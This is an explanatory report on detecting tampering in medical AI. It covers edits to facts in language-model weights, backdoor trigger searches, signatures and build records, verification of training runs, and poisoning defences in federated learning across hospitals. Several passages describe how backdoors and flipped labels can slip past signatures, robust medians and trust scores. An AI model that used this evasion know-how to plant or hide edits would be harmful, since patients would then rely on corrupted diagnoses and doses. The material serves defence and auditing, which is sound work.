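### Looking for an edit in the weights

A hospital can tell whether a weights file has changed by checking it against a trusted copy or that copy's hash. If the hospital has neither, it has to look for signs of editing in the model itself.

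A rank-one edit can change all 64 million weights in a matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, but the change is so regular that 20,000 numbers are enough to describe it. A computer can break any matrix down into a sum of rank-one matrices and list them from strongest to weakest. If the edit is strong compared with the matrix's ordinary contents, it should appear near the top of the list.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* to undo edits without the original weights. They removed up to 15 of the strongest components and checked whether the model returned to its original answer. In a separate method, they trained the rest of the model to output the planted answer from an edited matrix. The table gives the results for rank-one edits of general facts, using each model's best setting for undoing them.

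| Model | Named the planted answer | Returned to the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-J | 98% | 80% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 63% |

Undoing an edit was harder in the newer models, and the structure of the matrices helps explain why. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. In Llama-3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components.

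An investigator who knows the planted answer can search for questions that produce it. But the method needs training on hundreds of example edits to the same type of model, and it starts with a matrix already known to have been edited. A program trained only to name planted answers would presumably name one even for an intact matrix, so the 91% accuracy doesn't measure how often the method would detect an attack.

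Youssef and colleagues also tested a way to tell edited weights from intact ones. They removed different numbers of strong components, had each version of the model continue 100 ordinary texts, and counted the different continuations of each text. For GPT-J, the average was 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with intact ones. For Llama-3, it was 1.84 and 1.36. A hospital would need to choose a cutoff between these averages, and the rate of false alarms would depend on how much the count varies among intact models. An alarm also wouldn't show bad intent, since developers use the same editing methods to correct outdated facts.

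Holmov and colleagues trained a mask that sets selected weights in an edited layer to zero. The same mask reversed 68% to 82% of edits not used in its training, while removing at most about 15% of the layer's weights. This suggests that the edits suppress the original fact without erasing it, and that different edits do so in a similar way. The researchers needed thousands of example edits and the original model's outputs to train the mask. A hospital with only a suspect model couldn't train one, but someone else could publish a mask for a widely used model.

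### Probing individual facts

An edited model may also process a false fact differently from facts it learned in normal training. In 2024, *Has this Fact been Edited?* tested two signs of this: the model's internal activity when it reads a question, and the probabilities it gives to possible next words. A probe is a small classifier trained on known examples to separate edited facts from unedited ones using such signs. Some editing methods also raised the probabilities of unedited facts, which makes the second sign less reliable.

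Results from Holmov and colleagues suggest that confidence alone won't be enough to detect edits in newer models. GPT-2 XL gave original facts an average probability of 0.045 before editing and planted facts an average of 0.87 afterwards, and the two sets of values hardly overlapped. In Llama-3.2, they overlapped heavily. If both sets followed bell curves of equal width, a planted fact would have a higher probability than an original one more than 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL but only about 60% of the time in Llama-3.2. These percentages are rough because the real values don't follow such curves closely.

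Youssef and colleagues call fact-by-fact checks impractical because the auditor needs a list of facts that might be false. That objection is strong for a general chatbot but weaker in medicine, where a hospital pharmacist can list maximum doses, dangerous drug combinations and treatments that are unsafe for children. These are also the facts an attacker would have most reason to change. Such a list would cover both false claims that Han and colleagues use as illustrations, about the maximum dose of acetaminophen and the safety of aspirin for children.

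The simplest check is to ask the model about each fact and compare its answer with a current drug reference. Suppose an auditor asks about each of the 2,000 facts on the list in three different ways. If a planted fact shows up in half of the answers, and the three answers are independent, the auditor has an 87.5% chance of seeing it at least once. The real chance would be somewhat lower, because a model that answers correctly under one wording is likely to answer correctly under another.

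The model's ordinary errors will outnumber planted ones. If it gets 5% of the 2,000 facts wrong without any attack, the auditor has about 100 errors to deal with. Which of them were planted hardly matters for patient safety, because a wrong maximum dose is dangerous either way. The hospital can check each error against the drug reference in a minute or two, so a false alarm about a single fact takes much less work to resolve than one that rejects a whole model.

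People should judge the answers or compare them with trusted reference data. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell normal responses from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Random guessing on an even mix would score about 50%, so GPT-4 probably accepted almost all the malicious responses as normal.

They also tried rewording the questions to see whether the answers stayed consistent. Rewording lowered the success rate of the fine-tuning attack by an average of 43 percentage points with GPT-4o, but only 17 with Llama-3.3. When they simulated an attacker who had prepared for this check, rewording lost most of its effect. Rewording is also a poor test for Han and colleagues' edits, because those carried over to paraphrases.

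### Searching for an unknown trigger

Testing a model on a list of facts won't reveal a backdoor, because the model answers correctly until the trigger appears. A trigger search works backwards from the model's outputs. For a pneumonia classifier, a program can start with images that clearly show pneumonia and look for the smallest mark that makes the model classify all of them as "no finding". At each step, it changes the mark in the direction that most reduces the model's pneumonia estimates. In an intact model, the program might have to alter several thousand of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. If altering nine pixels is enough, there is reason to suspect a backdoor.

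The auditor needs other marks for comparison to judge whether one is suspiciously small. For a network with 1,000 classes, the program can search for the smallest mark that leads to each class, and one unusually small mark would stand out. A model that only chooses between pneumonia and "no finding" gives the auditor just two marks to compare.

Models that nobody has tampered with can also react strongly to small marks. A network can use the source hospital to predict pneumonia, so a search might find a small mark typical of one hospital and raise a false alarm about an attack. The finding would still be useful, since a model that ignores signs of pneumonia because of a hospital's mark is unsafe whether or not anyone intended it.

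A search that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of trigger it looked for. A program that looks for small patches may miss a faint pattern across the whole image, and it can't find a trigger made of missing values in a patient record. In text, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, and trying 1,000 per second would take about 4,000 years. A program can use the weights to choose promising sequences instead, but it may overlook the trigger.

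Testing more ordinary cases doesn't solve this problem. If a model classifies 10,000 randomly chosen X-rays without an error, an auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate on such images is below about 3 in 10,000. But if none of those images contains the trigger, the test doesn't measure how the model classifies X-rays that do.

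## What do hashes, signatures and training records prove?

Searches for triggers and edits depend on guessing what the attacker did. A cryptographic check needs no such guess because it compares a file with an earlier record of it and detects any difference. The record only describes what the file contained when the record was made, so the check can't detect earlier tampering.

### Hashes and signatures

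A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single label from 1 to 0 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 code. Two different codes show that the files differ, but not where or by how much.

If the hash is stored next to the file, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature prevents this. The signer combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that hash, but can't make a new signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the signer read the file, and anyone who steals the key can sign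 anything.

| File | Tampering that changes the hash | Harmless edit that also changes it | Tampering that the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Adding a trigger in the archive | Removing the patient's name | Changes at the scanner, before anyone records a hash |
| Label table | Flipping labels after recording | Sorting the rows | Flips during labelling |
| Configuration file | Changing a class weight in the file | Adding a comment | A different value entered when the run starts |
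| Weights | Editing one fact | Converting to another file format | A backdoor from training, or a change in memory after loading |

A hospital can cover a million X-rays with one signature. A program hashes each image, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash remains. The hospital then signs that hash. To check one X-ray later, an auditor needs only the image, the signed hash and about 20 hashes from the earlier rounds, because 20 rounds of pairing are enough for a million images.

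### One label table over four days

A hospital creates a table of 10,000 labels on Monday, and someone flips 75 of them on Tuesday. The data manager signs the table on Wednesday, and someone flips another 40 labels on Thursday.

| Day | Event | Hash of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Created | A |
| Tuesday | 75 labels flipped | B |
| Wednesday | Signed | B |
| Thursday | 40 labels flipped | C |

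On Friday, an auditor calculates hash C, but the signature is for hash B, so the auditor knows that the table has changed since Wednesday. The hospital restores Wednesday's copy from a backup, and the signature is valid again. That copy still contains the 75 label flips from Tuesday, because the data manager signed the table after they were made.

If a hospital records a hash of its label table on Monday, checking the table against that hash will expose a change made on Tuesday. It won't detect false labels that an annotator entered while creating the table. A cryptographic check protects a file only after the hash or signature is recorded, and only against people who aren't authorised to make a new record. An authorised annotator can flip labels later and submit them as corrections, and the hospital will sign the new version as usual.

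If the hospital corrects the signed table and signs it again, the old signature stays valid, so an attacker can put back the earlier version and it will still pass the check. The hospital therefore needs a record of which version is current. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends recording dataset hashes in an append-only log before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the history afterwards.

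### Signed models

A model usually consists of several files, and replacing the label map can do as much harm as editing the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard way to sign a model's files together. A program hashes every file, including weights and configuration files, and signs the list of hashes. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

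The signature also identifies the publisher. Maruseac says in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that security researchers have uploaded malicious copies of Llama to Hugging Face, a public model repository, to show that a familiar name isn't enough. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for another repository, Kaggle, that signs each model during upload. The prototype uses a short-lived certificate to tie the signature to the uploader's account and records the signing in a public log. There is no long-lived private key to steal, but someone who takes over the account could still sign models.

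Some model repositories have begun using signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In July 2026 Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload software generates signatures and its servers check them. He described automatic checks in PyTorch, a common training framework, as a future possibility. Separate signatures for datasets, which would matter most against flipped labels, were still only planned. These are general repositories, so their use of signatures is little evidence of whether hospitals check them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that mandatory signing increased the number of signatures and that dedicated tools improved their quality, which suggests that hospitals may have to require signatures from suppliers.

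NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. A signature made after such a change would still verify. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Even an early signature depends on the security of the computers that did the training, and Google (2025) limits its own guarantee to cases where nobody has compromised them. CoSAI also says a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

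### Build records and component lists

A signature on the weights doesn't show what went into them. Software companies have a format for recording what went into a piece of software, called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what a SLSA record contains: who or what built the software, the build's instructions, parameters and environment variables, and the hashes of everything the build depended on.

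For a pneumonia classifier, the builder would be the training service, the parameters would include the class weights, and the dependencies would include the images, the label table and the starting weights. If the approved class weight is 1 and the record shows 0.25, an auditor can see the difference without retraining. A related system, in-toto, covers a sequence of steps. According to *Atlas* (2025), which adapts these tools to machine learning, in-toto can confirm that only the expected parties carried out each step, and in the expected order. An edit between training and release could then show up as a file whose hash doesn't match the previous step's output.

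A bill of materials lists a product's components. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI that can list models, datasets and configurations. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that such a list describes what a product contains, not how it was made. A list might correctly name the label table and the training script without showing that an engineer changed a setting for the final run.

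All of these records are statements by whoever signs them. CoSAI recommends that users first decide whose statements to trust, and stop trusting a signer whose statement turns out to be false. This is reasonable for suppliers who depend on their reputation, but it protects less against an insider at a trusted supplier. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating such records as automatic proof that a system is safe.

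### The signed model and the copy that people run

A hospital that runs a language model on its own computers often uses a compressed copy, with each weight rounded to about four bits. The signature on the original weights doesn't cover this copy, which usually comes from someone else. That person can sign the copy, but the signature would only show who made it. An auditor can confirm that the copy came from the original only by repeating the compression and comparing the hashes.

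In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face to see how often this is possible. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler settings and processor type, although the original weights and other inputs were obtainable for up to 148 of them.

These details matter because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might calculate $1.23\times4.56-5.61$. The product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives −0.0012. Some processors combine multiplication and addition into one operation that rounds only at the end, and others round after each step, so two honest people can get slightly different compressed weights and therefore different hashes.

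Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories. Using only the models' description pages, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven after adding the compiler's rounding setting and the exact number format for each part of the model. In one test, the setting that made different computers produce matching results changed the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. The remaining obstacle for recent models is therefore mostly missing documentation.

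Accepting small differences instead of requiring an exact match would be risky. Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit could escape their statistical test for tampering, which allowed for ordinary rounding differences. But even an exact match can't detect a backdoor that was already in the original weights and designed to appear after compression. Compressing those weights without tampering still produces the backdoor, so the hashes will match.

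### Signatures in medical images

DICOM's *Supplement 41* added digital signatures to the standard years ago. It calls them a first step towards checking an image's integrity over its lifetime and says they don't provide comprehensive security. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024) defines a creator signature, which shows that the pixels haven't changed since the image was created. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) describes an authorization signature, which shows that the pixels are the ones the technician or physician saw when approving the image.

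A creator signature from the scanner would make the archive a more reliable reference for checking training images, because a valid signature shows that the archived copy has not changed since the scanner signed it. Checking the signature would detect a tumour added to a stored scan, but not a change made inside the scanner before signing.

The DICOM signature doesn't protect the label table, which is a separate file. It may not protect everything in the image file either, because the signer chooses which data elements to cover, as LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures* explains. If these include the patient's name, removing the name for research breaks the signature. Shrinking the image for training changes the pixels, so a hospital has to check the signature before preprocessing and record a new hash afterwards.

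The 2026 edition still permits two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have made pairs of different files that share a hash under each function, so SHA-256 is safer.

Creator signatures are weakened more by being optional than by any technical flaw. If most images in an archive are unsigned, an attacker can alter a signed image and delete its signature without making it stand out. An expert in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* wants receivers to check signatures routinely and show a warning when one is missing. He also says that hospitals can't use most of DICOM's security features because manufacturers haven't implemented them. An interview in Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack* gives a similar account and adds that managing keys and certificates is complicated. These are expert opinions, not surveys, so they don't show how many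 hospitals use signatures today.

### Recomputing part of a training run

Repeated training runs seldom produce identical weights, even without tampering, so a verifier can't check training by comparing hashes of the finished models, although this can work for compression. The verifier has to repeat short segments of the training instead, an approach Jia and colleagues tested.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) uses this to let a trainer show that it did the work behind a model, either to settle a dispute over ownership or to reassure a customer who paid for the training. The trainer saves checkpoints along the way and records which cases it used between them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a valid log as one in which every step satisfies

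$$d\bigl(\theta_{i+1},\,g(\theta_i,x_i)\bigr)\le\epsilon$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a saved checkpoint, $x_i$ is the data used next, $g$ is the training procedure and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for rounding. The verifier usually recomputes only some of the steps. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses a hash tree of the checkpoints and data so that the trainer can't change them after learning which steps the verifier has chosen. Checking more steps takes more computation but gives greater assurance.

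Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a version in which the trainer and the verifier first agree on the data and settings. The trainer commits to its checkpoints by recording their root hash, and the verifier then repeats ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps. For each segment, the verifier calculates

$$e=\frac{\lVert\hat w-w'\rVert}{\lVert\hat w-w\rVert}$$

where $w$ is the starting weights, $w'$ is the trainer's recorded result and $\hat w$ is the verifier's result. If a single weight starts at 2.00, the trainer records 2.50 and the verifier gets 2.49, the error is about 0.02. If the trainer skipped the work and recorded 2.00 again, the error is 1.

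They tested three small networks, including one for everyday photographs, and the method rejected every run in which the trainer had secretly corrupted 10% or more of the training data. For the two classifiers, this meant flipping labels. These runs failed because the verifier used the agreed data and got different weights. A trainer who skipped 10% of the work escaped in 31% to 47% of runs, depending on the network. If a share $s$ of the segments is fake, the chance that $k$ random checks all miss them is at most about

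$$(1-s)^k$$

which is 35% for ten checks. With 29 checks it falls below 5%. If the trainer alters only one segment, the ten checks include it just 1.5% to 12% of the time.

Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model. The largest network tested had about 500,000 weights, while DenseNet121, which Kulkarni and colleagues used for pneumonia, has about 7 million.

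Even at this size, training is hard to verify when runs don't repeat exactly. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. For the photograph network, Nguyen and colleagues had to set the permitted error between 0.05 and 0.84, depending on the run used to calibrate it. At 0.84, a recorded result can pass even if it differs from the verifier's result by more than four fifths of the distance the weights moved. The method also rejected 4.4% of honest runs for this network. Flipping 0.75% of the labels, as in the example with 10,000 X-rays, might change each segment too little to exceed the limit.

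Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can produce a log that passes proof-of-learning checks with less computation than honest training, but they did not test such an attack on their own method. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argues that these checks are less secure than people assume. *SciCheck* has another gap that is easier to close. As the method is described, a trainer could record an honest run and then deliver a different model. The verifier can prevent this by also checking that each segment starts where the last one ended and that the final checkpoint is the delivered model.

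### Did the training use the stated data?

A log of checkpoints and data might also show which dataset a developer used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) discusses having a verifier demand a full training transcript, including the settings, data and saved weights, but predicts that developers would be unwilling to hand these over. A hospital would also have to protect its patients' privacy.

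Even a complete log may not prove which data the trainer used, because different data can change the weights in the same way. In a model with one weight, two cases that push it by 3 and −1 have the same average effect as two cases that each push it by 1. A log that names the second pair fits the result just as well, even if the trainer used the first. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* uses the term "forgeability" for replacing some training data in the log while keeping the updates almost the same. Logging the dataset's hash before training stops the trainer from inventing a new dataset afterwards, but the trainer could still misreport which cases in the original dataset produced each update.

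### Proofs that keep the weights and data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. In principle, a company could prove that it trained a model by a stated method on data with a particular hash, without showing the patients' records. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early proofs of training covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. The training procedure stays public, which may deter companies that regard it as a trade secret.

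The time needed to generate proofs is the main obstacle for larger networks. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an existing system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network. One pass through the 26,684 pneumonia X-rays in batches of 16 takes 1,668 steps. Proving them one after another at Kaizen's speed would take about 17 days, and training usually needs several passes.

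Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving training out of the proof. The company first commits to its weights, then an auditor chooses test cases, and the company proves what score those weights achieve. The parts of the calculation that they measured took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Although the paper's title includes the words "proof of training", the method is a behavioural check with secret weights. It could still help a hospital buying a model, which could choose pneumonia cases from each subgroup after the company has committed, when it's too late to tune the model to those cases. The proof uses a rounded copy of the weights, so the hospital should check that the model it runs matches that copy. Like other behavioural checks, the method can miss a backdoor.

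### Correct records of false labels

If an annotator flips 75 pneumonia labels before the hospital records the first hash, all of these checks can still pass. The table matches its hash, and the build record correctly names the table and the settings. A verifier who repeats part of the training gets matching weights because both runs use the same false labels. A zero-knowledge proof would correctly confirm that training followed the stated method on the recorded data. The signature on the finished model is also valid.

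Good records make the harm easier to trace once someone finds it. If a hospital has recorded who set each label and when, it can look for other false labels from the same person and find out which models need retraining. Maruseac describes a tool called GUAC that can use signed records to list every model that depends on a bad dataset. A hospital can do this for its own models if it keeps the records, whether or not the law requires it to. For downloaded models, the information is often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets in the metadata.

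## What changes when hospitals train a model together?

In federated learning, hospitals train a model together without sharing patient data, so no single auditor can look at all the images, labels and settings. A central check can use only the results of each hospital's training.

### One round of training

A central server sends the current weights to every hospital. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients for a short time and sends back an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the old weights:

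$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\sum_i p_i\,\Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the update from hospital $i$, and $p_i$ is that hospital's share in the average. The shares can be equal or proportional to the number of patients. The server then sends out the new weights and the next round begins.

An update is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and many causes can produce the same number. Suppose a model has one weight and one feature $x$, which is 1 if the X-ray shows an opacity and −1 if it doesn't. The weight starts at 0, so the model initially gives every patient a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 1, training on one patient with label $y$ changes the weight by $(y-0.5)\,x$.

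| What happens at the hospital | Update |
|---|---|
| It trains on a patient with an opacity and pneumonia | +0.5 |
| Someone flips this patient's label | −0.5 |
| Someone erases the opacity from the image | −0.5 |
| Someone reverses the sign of the loss in the local training script | −0.5 |
| Someone edits the update before sending it | −0.5 |
| It trains on a healthy patient whose opacity is an old scar | −0.5 |

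The server receives the same number in each of the last five cases, including the last, in which the hospital is honest. The images and labels that would distinguish these cases stay at the hospital. A proof of correct local training could rule out the reversed sign and the edited update, but not the flipped label or the erased opacity.

Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a compromised hospital makes a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers. They estimate that the attack would take more than a year to discover because its source is so hard to trace.

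### Averages that one hospital can't control

An attacker who edits the update directly can send any number at all. Suppose five hospitals have equal weight. Four send +1 and the fifth sends −9. The mean is

$$\frac{1+1+1+1-9}{5}=-1$$

so the model moves in the wrong direction although four of the five hospitals agree. Three other ways of combining the updates give +1.

The median is the middle value when the server sorts the updates. Here the sorted updates are −9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the median is 1. For a real network, the server computes the median separately for each weight. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest, where $f$ is the assumed number of attackers. With $f=1$, three values of 1 remain, so the mean is 1. But if two hospitals send −9 and $f$ is still 1, the remaining values are −9, 1 and 1, and their mean is about −2.3.

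Krum, a distance-based method, adds up the squared distances from each of the $n$ updates to its $n-f-2$ nearest others, then selects the one whole update with the smallest total. With five hospitals and $f=1$, it uses the two nearest. Each honest update has a total of 0, and the attacker's has $10^2+10^2=200$. If $f$ were 2, Krum would use only the nearest update, and two attackers who both send −9 would also have a total of 0. Krum therefore needs at least $2f+3$ hospitals. Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then trims the selected updates, needs at least $4f+3$.

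| Method | Attackers tolerated among 4 hospitals | Among 6 | Among 20 | Limit for large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Median or trimmed mean | 1 | 2 | 9 | Just under half |
| Krum | 0 | 1 | 8 | Just under half |
| Bulyan | 0 | 0 | 4 | Just under a quarter |

The first two columns matter most in medicine. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) reports that clinical collaborations typically connect only three to six hospitals, while researchers usually test these methods on 20 to 100 simulated participants.

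An attacker can still affect the result of a method that tolerates attackers. Suppose four honest hospitals send 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8, whose mean and median are both 1.0. If a fifth hospital sends −9, the median falls to 0.8. If it sends 0.3 instead, the median still falls to 0.8, but the mean falls only to 0.86. An attacker can therefore send a number within the normal range and shift the median more than the mean.

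Malkani found this effect in heart disease records from four hospitals. An attack that stayed close to the honest updates lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 percentage points when updates were combined using the median, but by only 0.3 points when they were averaged.

Flipped labels also tend to produce updates of normal size, because the updates come from ordinary training. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiments on everyday photographs, carefully chosen flips still lowered accuracy under two robust methods, including the trimmed mean. The damage came close to that of a well-known attack that edits updates directly.

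### What happened with medical data

In split federated learning, each participant runs only the first layers of the network and sends the results to a server, which runs the rest. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025) tested attacks on this setup using heartbeat recordings from the public MIT-BIH collection, divided among five participants. When two of the five replaced all their heartbeat labels with a single class, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 33.9%. When participants ran more of the layers, it fell to 26.5%. The paper reports the first result as a 61.89% drop, which is relative to the starting accuracy and equals a fall of 55 percentage points.

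The researchers suggested defences but did not test any. This attack would be easy to notice, because participants in split federated learning send their labels to the server with the network's results. Counting those labels would show that two participants had only one kind of heartbeat. The participants were also simulated, each with an equal share of one dataset, so the experiment leaves out the differences between real hospitals.

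Backdoors can also spread through a shared model. In *Secure yet fragile* (2026), when the server used ordinary averaging, a trigger planted by compromised participants worked on up to 99.93% of test images in one medical dataset and 100% in another. One alternative to averaging cut the attack's success rate to zero on images of abdominal organs but remained highly vulnerable on another dataset, so a defense that works on one kind of image offers only weak evidence of protection on another.

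In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of corrupted scans when there are real differences between hospitals. Their model turns an MRI scan of the brain into an artificial CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. Four centres trained it on data from 14 to 29 patients each, and a fifth only tested it. The researchers corrupted one centre's scans at a time by blending in random noise. The table gives the average error at the fifth centre in Hounsfield units, the CT scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000.

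| Corrupted centre | Share of noise | Error with averaging | Error with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 107 | 109 |
| B (14 patients) | 10% | 104 | 108 |
| B | 100% | 223 | 111 |
| D (29 patients) | 10% | 121 | 109 |
| D | 50% | 207 | 114 |
| D | 100% | 787 | 131 |

The median prevented most of the damage from heavy noise, but when centre D sent pure noise, the error at centre C was still about 30 units above normal. With 10% noise, the median had no consistent advantage. Raggio and colleagues suggest that such noise may look like an ordinary difference between scanners. A small, steady error could matter in radiotherapy because the CT values are used to calculate the dose.

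Malkani's study covers more methods and uses three datasets naturally divided by hospital or region. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker, with several kinds of attack, including flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise.

| Data | Sites | Average loss with equal-weight averaging | Average loss with robust methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 4 | 6.6 points | 6.0 to 8.4 points |
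| Breast cancer survival | 6 | 8.8 points | 1.5 to 2.9 points |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 6 | 9.4 points | 2.2 to 5.5 points |

(The heart disease range is for methods that give every hospital equal weight.)

The first row makes the robust methods look worse than they are, because a hospital that attacks also stops contributing honest data, and no method of averaging can replace that data. Malkani measured this loss separately by training without the hospital. When the largest heart disease hospital, which had 41% of the patients, attacked, the median lost about 19 points. Training without that hospital also lost about 19 points, so the attack itself added practically nothing to the loss.

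When the largest of the six skin lesion centres attacked alone, the attack itself lowered performance by 8.5 points with averaging and 3.8 with the median. When a second centre joined it, the drop grew to 12.0 points with averaging and 6.9 with the median. The median reduced the drop by about five points in both cases, but the remaining drop nearly doubled when the second centre joined. The study used only simple models, such as logistic regression, so the figures may not apply to deep networks trained in full.

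### When one hospital has most of the patients

Giving larger hospitals more weight usually improves a model when everyone is honest, but it can also remove the protection of the median. In the example with five hospitals, suppose the one that sends −9 has 53% of the patients. A weighted median sorts the values and takes the one at which the running total of the weights reaches half of the full total. Here that value is −9, even though the other four hospitals agree on +1.

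The largest skin lesion centre had 53.4% of the training images. When it attacked, the attack itself caused a loss of 25.1 points with the weighted median and 3.8 with the ordinary median. The weighted median did harm even without an attacker, because the largest centre alone determined the shared model. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging.

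Malkani proposes removing extreme values by counting hospitals, and applying the weights only afterwards. With this trimmed mean, the attack lowered performance by 3.0 points. The study assumes that hospitals report their patient numbers truthfully. A dishonest hospital could exaggerate its count to gain weight, so the server needs independent confirmation of the patient numbers.

### Newer work on flipped labels

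Hospitals can also train a shared image generator, for example to produce artificial X-rays of a chosen disease. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied flipped labels in such generators, using handwritten characters and everyday photographs instead of medical images. If a share $\alpha$ of 50 equal participants relabels all its images of one class as another equally common class, and counts each of them $r$ times in training, the share of wrong images under the second label is

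$$\beta=\frac{\alpha r}{1+\alpha r}$$

With ten dishonest participants and $r=1$, one in six images is wrong. With $r=5$, it is one in two.

Shah and Ghosh show that, for small values of $\beta$, the generated images become more like the wrong class in proportion to $\beta$, while their distance from the correct class grows only with $\beta^2$. They conclude that the attack is effective but difficult to detect. Their measurements only weakly support the claim that it is difficult to detect. For handwritten characters, the distance from the correct class rose from 0.4 without an attack to 33 at $\beta=0.33$, and then only to 41 at $\beta=0.75$. If it grew with $\beta^2$, it should have increased about fivefold between $\beta=0.33$ and $\beta=0.75$. The experiments also don't test detection, because the server had no defence. A hospital could generate a hundred images for each label and ask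 a radiologist to look at them, which requires no access to patient data.

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, propose a check for flipped labels that doesn't compare updates. Before each round of training, every participant tests the shared model on its own labels and reports the accuracy. A model that has learned mostly from correct labels will score badly on flipped ones. The server gives all participants the same trust score at first, then changes each score by

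$$\pm\,0.1\,(a_i-\bar a)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the participant's accuracy and $\bar a$ is the average. The sign is negative for anyone below average. The server rescales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as weights in the next average. It excludes a participant after six rounds with a score close to zero.

The tests used only handwritten digits and everyday photographs, with 40% of participants swapping all their labels in pairs. AntiFLipper identified every attacker without a false alarm. On unevenly divided photographs, accuracy averaged 68% over the training run, compared with 51% for ordinary averaging and 61% for the median. The method needs little computing on the server, but it relies on software that participants can't tamper with, because a dishonest hospital could otherwise report a normal accuracy.

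Swapping every label is also the easiest case to detect. Suppose one of 20 hospitals has 10,000 X-rays and someone there flips 75 labels in a small subgroup. The hospital's reported accuracy falls by at most 0.75 percentage points, which lowers its trust score by less than 0.00001 per round. The score starts at 0.05, so even 100 rounds would barely change it.

### When an honest hospital looks like an attacker

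The same rule can exclude an honest hospital. If a children's hospital scores 20 percentage points below the average because the model has learned mostly from adults, its trust falls by 0.004 per round and reaches zero after about 13 rounds. The server excludes it about five rounds later. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such a hospital from one with flipped labels.

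Robust averaging can discard real differences between hospitals, much as outlier filters remove rare patients. If the fifth hospital in the earlier example sends −9 because its patients really are different, the median discards what it has learned. Malkani measured this effect in runs without an attacker. In the heart disease data, the median roughly halved the influence of the smallest hospital, which had 30 training patients. In the skin lesion data, it roughly halved the influence of the largest centre, and average accuracy across the lesion types fell from 49.6% to 44.3%.

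Krum did much worse because it keeps only one hospital's update per round. For breast cancer survival, it selected the region with only 40 training patients more than four times as often as it would have if it had selected every region equally. The resulting model correctly ordered 69% of patient pairs by survival, compared with 82% under averaging.

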